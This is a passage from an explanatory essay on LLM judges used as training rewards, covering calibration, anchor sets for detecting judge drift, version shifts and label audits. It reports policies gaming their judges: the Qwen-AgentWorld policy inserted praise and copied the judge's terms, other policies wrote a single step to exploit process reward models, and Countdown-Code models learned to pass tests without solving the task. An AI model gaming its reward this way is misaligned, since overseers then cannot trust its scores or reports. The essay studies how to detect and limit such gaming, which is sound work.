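Having a verifier clearly helped, because the word-for-word check rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Updating the verifier with the filter was only 0.4 points better than never updating it, and updating it without the filter was 1.1 points worse. So the filter prevented harm, but there is little sign that the verifier learned much. Replacing the word-for-word check with a far larger outside judge also left the score at 47.2.

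SPELL's reference answers aren't outside truth either, since the model that answers the questions also writes them. If the questioner misreads a document, a responder with the same misreading earns the reward. Yang, Shen and colleagues expect most questions with wrong references to have success rates near 0 or 1, and they reward the questioner most when the responder matches the reference half the time. But a wrong reference matched half the time would also earn the questioner the highest reward.

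Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's 2025 model, extends the idea to tasks with no reference answer, such as creative writing. The model compares pairs of its own answers using rubrics, some of them written by people. It first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, developers keep updating the judge with the model's latest answers to problems that software can check. The judge therefore learns from the model's current mistakes, which is an advantage over using stored labels.

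The developers argue that better judgement on checkable problems carries over to problems that can't be checked. SPELL is weak evidence for this, since its test questions mostly have short answers like those the word-for-word check can handle. Some skills should transfer, such as noticing that a conclusion contradicts an earlier step, but others may mislead. For example, a judge could learn from mathematics that solutions which double-check their result are usually right, and then overrate essays that merely sound careful.

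*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) instead keeps the judge unchanged and adds a software check. The policy predicts how a computer system will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model scores each prediction from 5 to 25 for qualities such as factual accuracy and realism. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The team combines the language model's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1.

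The policy learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The team credits the software check with helping to stop this, but the team also had the judge compare predictable content with the true output exactly, and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge. If the 9 to 1 ratio is a weighting within each prediction, the check alone would probably have been too weak, because praise that raised the judge's score from 15 to 20 would add 4.5 points to the reward, while failing the check would subtract 2.5.

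*Qwen-AgentWorld* also shows that a judge can give a poor training signal even when it sees the correct answer. In one setup, the judge saw the system's real response and chose which of two predictions was closer to it. Training was slow because a choice between two plausible predictions gives little information and the judge's preference was unstable.

### Calibrating a judge once

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match the share of answers that are correct, so about 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. To measure the *calibration error*, researchers sort answers into ten bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, if a judge scores half the answers at 0.9 and half at 0.3, and 80 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent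 of the second are correct, the error is (0.10 + 0.05)/2, or 0.075.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrated a judge with labelled answers and then froze it. The judge, which their company makes, has about 26 billion parameters and an added component that turns its internal state directly into probabilities. For each answer, software asks whether the final result is correct, with the two options in both orders, and averages the probabilities to get p. It then converts p into the reward

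r = σ(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability. As when metrologists calibrate a balance, the constants come from comparing readings with known values, in this case 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had given to mathematics problems. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 updates. A control used the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model and calibration procedure as the new judge, but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. Software compared the 25,600 answers in each run with a key that did not affect the reward. The calibration error was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the control. The new judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of the inflation seen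 in Zhou's runs.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Control judge | 75.5% |
| New judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The new judge did as well as the answer key. But halving the calibration error gained only 1.3 points over the control, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to +3.1, so the policies may be equally good.

Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57 per cent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge had nothing useful to rank. The update also uses only the differences between scores for the same question, which discards much of what calibration provides. A badly calibrated judge can therefore still train a policy well if it ranks the answers to each question correctly. The new judge also ranked answers better than the control did, but this improvement was smaller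 than the one in calibration. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the new judge ranked it first 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for the control.

The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts, the judge's average estimated probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. The policy scored 74.1 per cent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 per cent when trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

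A change in the share of correct answers could produce this kind of overconfidence even if the judge were as good as before. About 36 per cent of the calibration answers were correct, which is odds of 0.56, while the odds on the hard problems were 0.20. Evidence just strong enough to give a calibration answer a probability of 0.5 would give an answer to a hard problem odds of 0.20/0.56, or a probability of about 0.27. So a developer who freezes a calibration has to recheck it whenever the questions or the policy's success rate change much.

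Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the calibration from mathematics to general knowledge, instruction following, graduate science and programming. In all four, it reduced the new judge's error but increased the control's. Even so, only 74 per cent of the programs that the new judge scored above 0.9 were correct, because reading a program often does not reveal the case in which it fails. Recalibrating with 100 labelled programs cut the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

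The company that makes the judge tested each reward in a single run, on mathematics only. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy, so the policy may simply have been learning from a much stronger model. The runs were also short, at 100 updates, while the majority-vote runs of Shafayat and colleagues began to collapse only after 400 or more.

### Waiting for the outcome

For forecasts, time eventually supplies the answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B to predict events from news published before a cutoff date. Each question asks whether something will happen by a later date, typically days or weeks away. The policy gives a probability p, and its reward is

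ln p if the event happened, and ln(1 − p) if it did not.

Under this rule, the policy earns the highest average score by answering honestly. If its evidence supports a 70 per cent chance, answering 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, while answering 0.9 earns −0.76, because the rule penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A separate frozen model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, uses later news to determine whether the event happened. It does not receive the policy's forecast, so the policy cannot influence its decision as it could an ordinary judge's.

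The researchers used 5,120 training questions with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested the model on later questions, 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated automatically. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

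| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat one about seven times its size. But the untrained model was barely more useful than answering 50 per cent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to be less confident, which a calibration like Agnihotri and Kapoor's could have achieved with far fewer labels. Turtel and colleagues didn't compare their training with such a calibration.

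All the events had already happened when training began, so the experiment did not test a system that waits for new outcomes as it learns. The questions were all yes-or-no, and the researchers dropped any that Gemini could not settle with high confidence. A model trained this way gets little practice with events whose outcome people dispute.

### Cost, coverage and what a policy could exploit

| Method | Outside truth | Main cost | Where it works | What the policy could exploit |
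|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers for some questions | 1 to 10% of questions | Finding the answers | Tasks where people can answer a representative sample | Judge errors on kinds of question that the sample misses |
| Judge trained on checkable tasks | Results of software checks | Building the tasks and updating the judge | In principle, anything the judge can grade | Judge errors that checkable tasks do not reveal |
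| Software check beside the judge | A check on some of the data | Writing the checks | Tasks with partly predictable results | The judge's share of the reward |
| Judge calibrated once and frozen | 100 to about 1,000 labelled answers | Running a large judge | Questions similar to the labelled ones | Any fixed error in the judge |
| Outcomes of events | One outcome per question | Waiting, or an archive of dated news | Forecasts with a clear result | Systematic errors in deciding outcomes, or leaked information |

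Outcomes are the hardest of these to exploit, but they cover the least. A policy could still learn to exploit errors in the process. If Gemini tended to mark an event as not having happened whenever the news didn't mention it, lower forecasts would earn more reward. An article that a newspaper updated after its listed date could also reveal the result. And a model whose forecasts people act on could influence the events, though not when all of them are in the past.

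Calibration needs few labels, but it changes only what the judge's scores mean, not their order. An answer that outscores an honest one by exploiting a flaw in the judge will still outscore it after calibration. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that policies exploited models that score each step of a solution, whether or not those models were trained on labels. In one run, the policy wrote a single step and stopped.

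*Reward Engine* (2026) describes a compromise between freezing a judge and constantly updating it. Before training, software tests the reward on counterexamples. It accepts a repair to the reward only if the repaired version still handles the earlier cases, then freezes the reward while it is in use. A developer could repeat this between rounds, checking the policy's newest answers against ground truth to find the counterexamples.

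### How far the 1 per cent result carries

Rentschler and Roberts showed that a 1 per cent share of outside truth was nearly enough for one small model on school arithmetic. They did not test other models, subjects or update rules with so few known answers, so their result does not show how much a different run needs. Their case was easy partly because every answer was a whole number, so a judge with the right answer could hardly miss a wrong one, and partly because the known answers were a sample of the same questions that the policy was training on.

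The second condition fails where people most need self-scoring. If a developer has known answers only for easy questions, the policy can learn to solve those properly and exploit the self-scoring on hard ones. The derivation above assumed that the policy can't tell which questions have known answers, but difficulty would be an obvious clue. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem in some runs, where small models kept exploiting the judge on unlabelled data even though their labelled data gave reasonable signals. One suggested remedy was to withhold the judge's reward from programs shorter than four lines.

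A small set of known answers can also miss rare tricks. If a trick works only on a kind of question that makes up 2 per cent of the training set, 75 randomly chosen known answers have a 22 per cent chance (0.98⁷⁵) of including none of that kind. With 750, or 10 per cent of GSM8K, the chance is negligible. The number of known answers for each kind of question therefore matters as well as the overall percentage.

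A small share of bad data can also do harm. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) gave models a task whose tests they could pass without solving the problem. When 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained this kind of cheating, the models learned it, and later reinforcement learning amplified it and spread it to other tasks. One wrong answer in every hundred known answers would probably do little damage, since Rahman and colleagues found that some models tolerate many wrong labels. But demonstrations of how to fool the judge give the policy a trick that it would otherwise have had to discover.

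## Fixed test items that show when the judge has changed

Developers can also check a judge against a small set of known verdicts that neither the judge nor the policy learns from. Suppose a company uses a judge to score its chatbot's answers, and the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.74 within a week. Either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter, and the company can't tell which from the average alone.

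*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with an *anchor set*, a collection of old answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores these answers while it scores new ones. The old answers and their human scores are fixed, so changes in the chatbot can't affect them. If the judge's scores move relative to the human ones, the judge has changed. BIPM made no comparison of this kind from 1992 to 2014.

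### A test that allows constant checking

A conventional test at the 5 per cent level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, but only if the developer looks once. With 27 independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 per cent. Monitoring means looking constantly, so Li uses a test that works like a series of bets on whether the judge has changed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies the stake by

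1 + λ (q₀ − g).

Here g is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q₀ is the average of g before monitoring began. The bettor chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the next score. This formula is a bet that the judge has become stricter, and its mirror image is a bet that the judge has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q₀ and the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game where the bettor can't go into debt, a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of *ever* reaching 100. The developer can therefore check after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. Li's judge scores five qualities of each answer, such as correctness and helpfulness, and betting in both directions on each quality makes ten bets. If the alarm sounds when any stake reaches 100, the chance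 of a false alarm when the judge hasn't changed is at most 10 per cent.

If the judge has changed, the stake tends to grow. If it grows by 5 per cent per anchor, it passes 100 after 95 anchors. With one anchor for every five new answers, that takes 475 new answers.

Li tried this on human-rated assistant answers and on summaries, in simulated runs of 1,200 items with a change of judge after item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors for every five new items. In one condition, a newer Gemini model that scored more leniently replaced the judge. In another, the same judge got a stricter prompt. The table compares Li's test with a conventional test repeated after every anchor, and with Page–Hinkley, an older method that Li tuned on extra runs without a change. Only alarms after the change count as detections.

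| Test and material | False alarms with no change | Newer model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test, answers | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated conventional test, answers | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, answers | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| Li's test, summaries | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Repeated conventional test, summaries | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, summaries | 3% | 40% | 100% |

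Li also reports that the test detected the newer model in all 60 runs on assistant answers, but that count appears to include two alarms that came before the change.

When the judge becomes stricter, the cause is harder to identify because scores fall and set off the company's ordinary alarm too. Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the ordinary one or within a set number of items after it. With a wait of 50 items, the rule wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. With a wait of 300, it made this mistake in 10 of 120, and in none of 120 runs on summaries. In half of these runs the chatbot had also become worse, but the rule reports only the judge because the ordinary alarm can't be trusted until the judge is fixed.

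With too few anchors, the rule can attribute a change in the judge to the chatbot, which is worse than detecting the change late. Li used 50 anchors, rescored one for every 20 items, and made a large artificial change to the judge alone. The ordinary monitor usually reacted first, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

Li designed the method for deployed products, but a developer could also apply it to training. In a self-rewarding loop the judge changes every round by design, so the developer would learn more from how far and in which direction its scores on the anchors move than from an alarm that it has changed.

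### When a new judge replaces the old one

The right response to a changed judge depends on how it has changed. If it now scores everything half a point lower, the developer can add half a point to each score. If it ranks answers in a different order, adjusting the scores will not restore the old ranking. If it gives almost every answer the same score, adjusting won't help either, because the scores barely distinguish better answers from worse ones.

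Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found an example of each when they had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. The anchors are 48 proposals, half of them chosen or built to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. The pool is a wider set of 220 to 300 proposals.

| Judges | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main change |
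|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Overall level |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | Loss of distinctions |

Some of the turnover in the top 30 per cent would have happened without a change of version, because a judge doesn't repeat its own scores exactly. Zhang and Yang had each version score the pool twice. They estimate that the change of version added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, respectively.

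The new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. These changes mostly cancel, so its average shifted only slightly. The new Mistral gave a single score to 93 per cent of the pool. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list the defects in flawed ones, so someone reading its comments would have had no reason to suspect the scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and the same model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

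*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of a model were not consistently better at judging relevance with the same prompt, and got some items wrong that earlier versions had got right.

Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything important. The audit checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether the ranking has changed by more than the old judge's own variation, and then whether the level has shifted. On a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it correctly identified a shift in level, but the anchors understated the size. The new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. It changed 12.5 per cent of accept-or-reject decisions on the anchors and 33 per cent on the pool, and adjusting the scores reduced the pool figure to 19 per cent.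 With Gemma, the anchors had overstated the shift. Anchors can behave differently from ordinary answers, just as a freeze-dried reference can behave differently from a patient's blood.

### Unchanged models with unstable verdicts

A judge may give different verdicts on the same input even when nobody has replaced it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which a commercial model ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then received the same requests again at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the rankings were identical, although Zhu and Zhang had decided before testing that the experiment they were planning required 99. The provider's responses gave no sign that anything had changed.

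A gradual change in the model was probably not the cause, since rankings in a follow-up matched about as often across different days (80.0 per cent) as within the same day (80.5 per cent). Typical match rates for four providers were between 74 and 88 per cent. A known explanation is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server with software meant to prevent this. Its rankings matched 98.7 per cent of the time when the server was quiet, but only 89.3 per cent when it was busy.

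Most of the differences were small. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the original 100 requests, and 98.6 per cent of all pairs kept their order. Averages change even less. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged comparison of two models altered 21.2 per cent of the results on individual prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved it by up to four points. An average over hundreds of anchors can therefore reveal a new judge, but a changed verdict on one anchor is very weak evidence of one.

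This noise weakens Li's guarantee, which requires the exact baseline q₀. Li's simulations had it because they reused stored scores. On a live service, a baseline from one pass over the anchors would be slightly wrong, and a test that runs long enough will detect that error and report it as a change in the judge. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would reduce the problem.

Repeating calls also makes rankings more consistent. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two rankings that each combined five calls agreed 98 per cent of the time. But repetition helps little when the judge scores items almost equally. In another of their tests, a model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and repeated rankings had a typical correlation of 0.40, below the required 0.90. The four solutions were often all right or all wrong, and the typical smallest gap between two estimates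 was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even a simulated design with 748,000 calls reached 0.90 in none of 500 trials.

### Correcting a biased average

To find out how good today's answers are, a developer can have people label a random sample of them and use the labels to correct the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula:

estimate = judge's average on all answers − average of (judge's score − human score) on the labelled answers.

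Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. People label 246 of them and find that the judge wrongly accepted 15 per cent of the sample and wrongly rejected 5 per cent. The judge's average is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70 per cent. Its 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 √(v_d/n + v_f/N),

where v_d is the variance of the judge's errors on the n labelled answers and v_f is the variance of its scores on all N answers. Here v_d is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19, and v_f is 0.16, which gives a margin of 5.5 points.

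Without the correction, the developer would report 80 per cent with a margin of only 0.8 points, and the figure would be wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that tests on raw judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people.

The correction removes the bias, but this judge saves very little labelling. Using only the 246 human labels would give a margin of 5.7 points, barely worse than the 5.5 with the judge. A judge that wrongly accepted 4 per cent and wrongly rejected 1 per cent would reduce the margin to 2.9. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human ones should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile, and in this example it is 0.24.

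*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit that matters for self-judging. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The formula works only if the labelled answers come from the same source as the rest. An anchor set from last year's model can show that the judge has changed, but a developer needs fresh labels to correct the judge's average on this year's answers.

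### How many labels an audit needs

The same arithmetic gives the size of an audit. If the judge errs on a share e of items, estimating e to within a margin d at 95 per cent confidence takes

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e)/d²

labels. For an error rate of 20 per cent and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246. A margin of 2 points takes 1,537. If the developer has no idea of the error rate, assuming 50 per cent is the safe choice and takes 385 labels for a margin of 5 points.

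These figures are for the error rate over all answers. To measure a false-positive rate of about 20 per cent with the same precision, the developer needs 246 *wrong* answers. If one answer in five is wrong, people have to label about 1,230 answers to find that many.

Detecting a change takes far fewer items if the old and new judges score the same ones. Suppose the new judge is wrong on 8 per cent of all items where the old one was right, and right on 2 per cent where the old one was wrong, so the error rate rises from 20 to 26 per cent. If the developer tests each judge on a different sample of 246 items, the difference has a margin of 7.4 points, and the 6-point change could be chance. If both judges score the same 246 items, the margin is 3.9 points and the change is clear. Reusing the items also requires no new labels.

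Much smaller sets make overreaction more likely. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a safety judge used as a training reward, with a threshold chosen from labelled items. The paper reports that applying the same rule to a new version of the judge would have moved the threshold to 0.86 because of only one or two items.

### What fixed items miss

Anchors are old answers, so they can't show whether the policy has found new answers that the judge overrates. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models trained on school arithmetic using a judge's verdicts. The judge accepted more and more of their answers while their accuracy stayed flat or fell.

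A rising score on fixed items has the same limit. The judge in *J-Zero* (2026) adapts to the policy during training. Its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent, which shows only that the judge kept its general ability.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company-scale system that checks its judge against new human labels every week. At least three people rate about 300 recent outputs, with extra weight on new catalogue items. The judge passes if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. It passed every week of a large online trial, but reviewers kept finding kinds of failure that the agreement scores had missed.

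Fixed items can also leak into training. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and cite repeated warnings that models can score too well on tests they have seen. A judge that has memorised the anchors' human scores will keep reproducing them after its other verdicts have drifted. If it has memorised half of those scores, the average shift on the anchors is half the real one. Li's test would then need roughly four times as many anchors to detect the shift, because the stake's growth depends on the square of the shift.

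A developer could keep some anchors in reserve and use them rarely, much as BIPM does with three of its working standards. If the judge's scores match human judgments far better on the regular anchors than on the reserve, the regular ones have probably leaked. When the developer replaces them, the same judge should score the old and new sets, or the change of anchors could look like a change in the judge.

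Finally, the human labels can go out of date, as when a company that wanted thorough answers comes to want short ones. If the developer updates the judge to match, Li's test will wrongly show that the judge has drifted, because the labels still reflect the old preference. If the developer leaves the judge alone, it will keep rewarding answers people no longer want, and the test won't detect the problem. Few developers seem to check for outdated labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, found only two sources with monitoring for changes in the right output for a given input.

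Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically. Some labels will differ even if nobody's preferences have changed, because people don't score consistently. A developer can measure that inconsistency by having raters score some anchors twice within a few weeks, and treat only larger differences from the old labels as a change in what people want.
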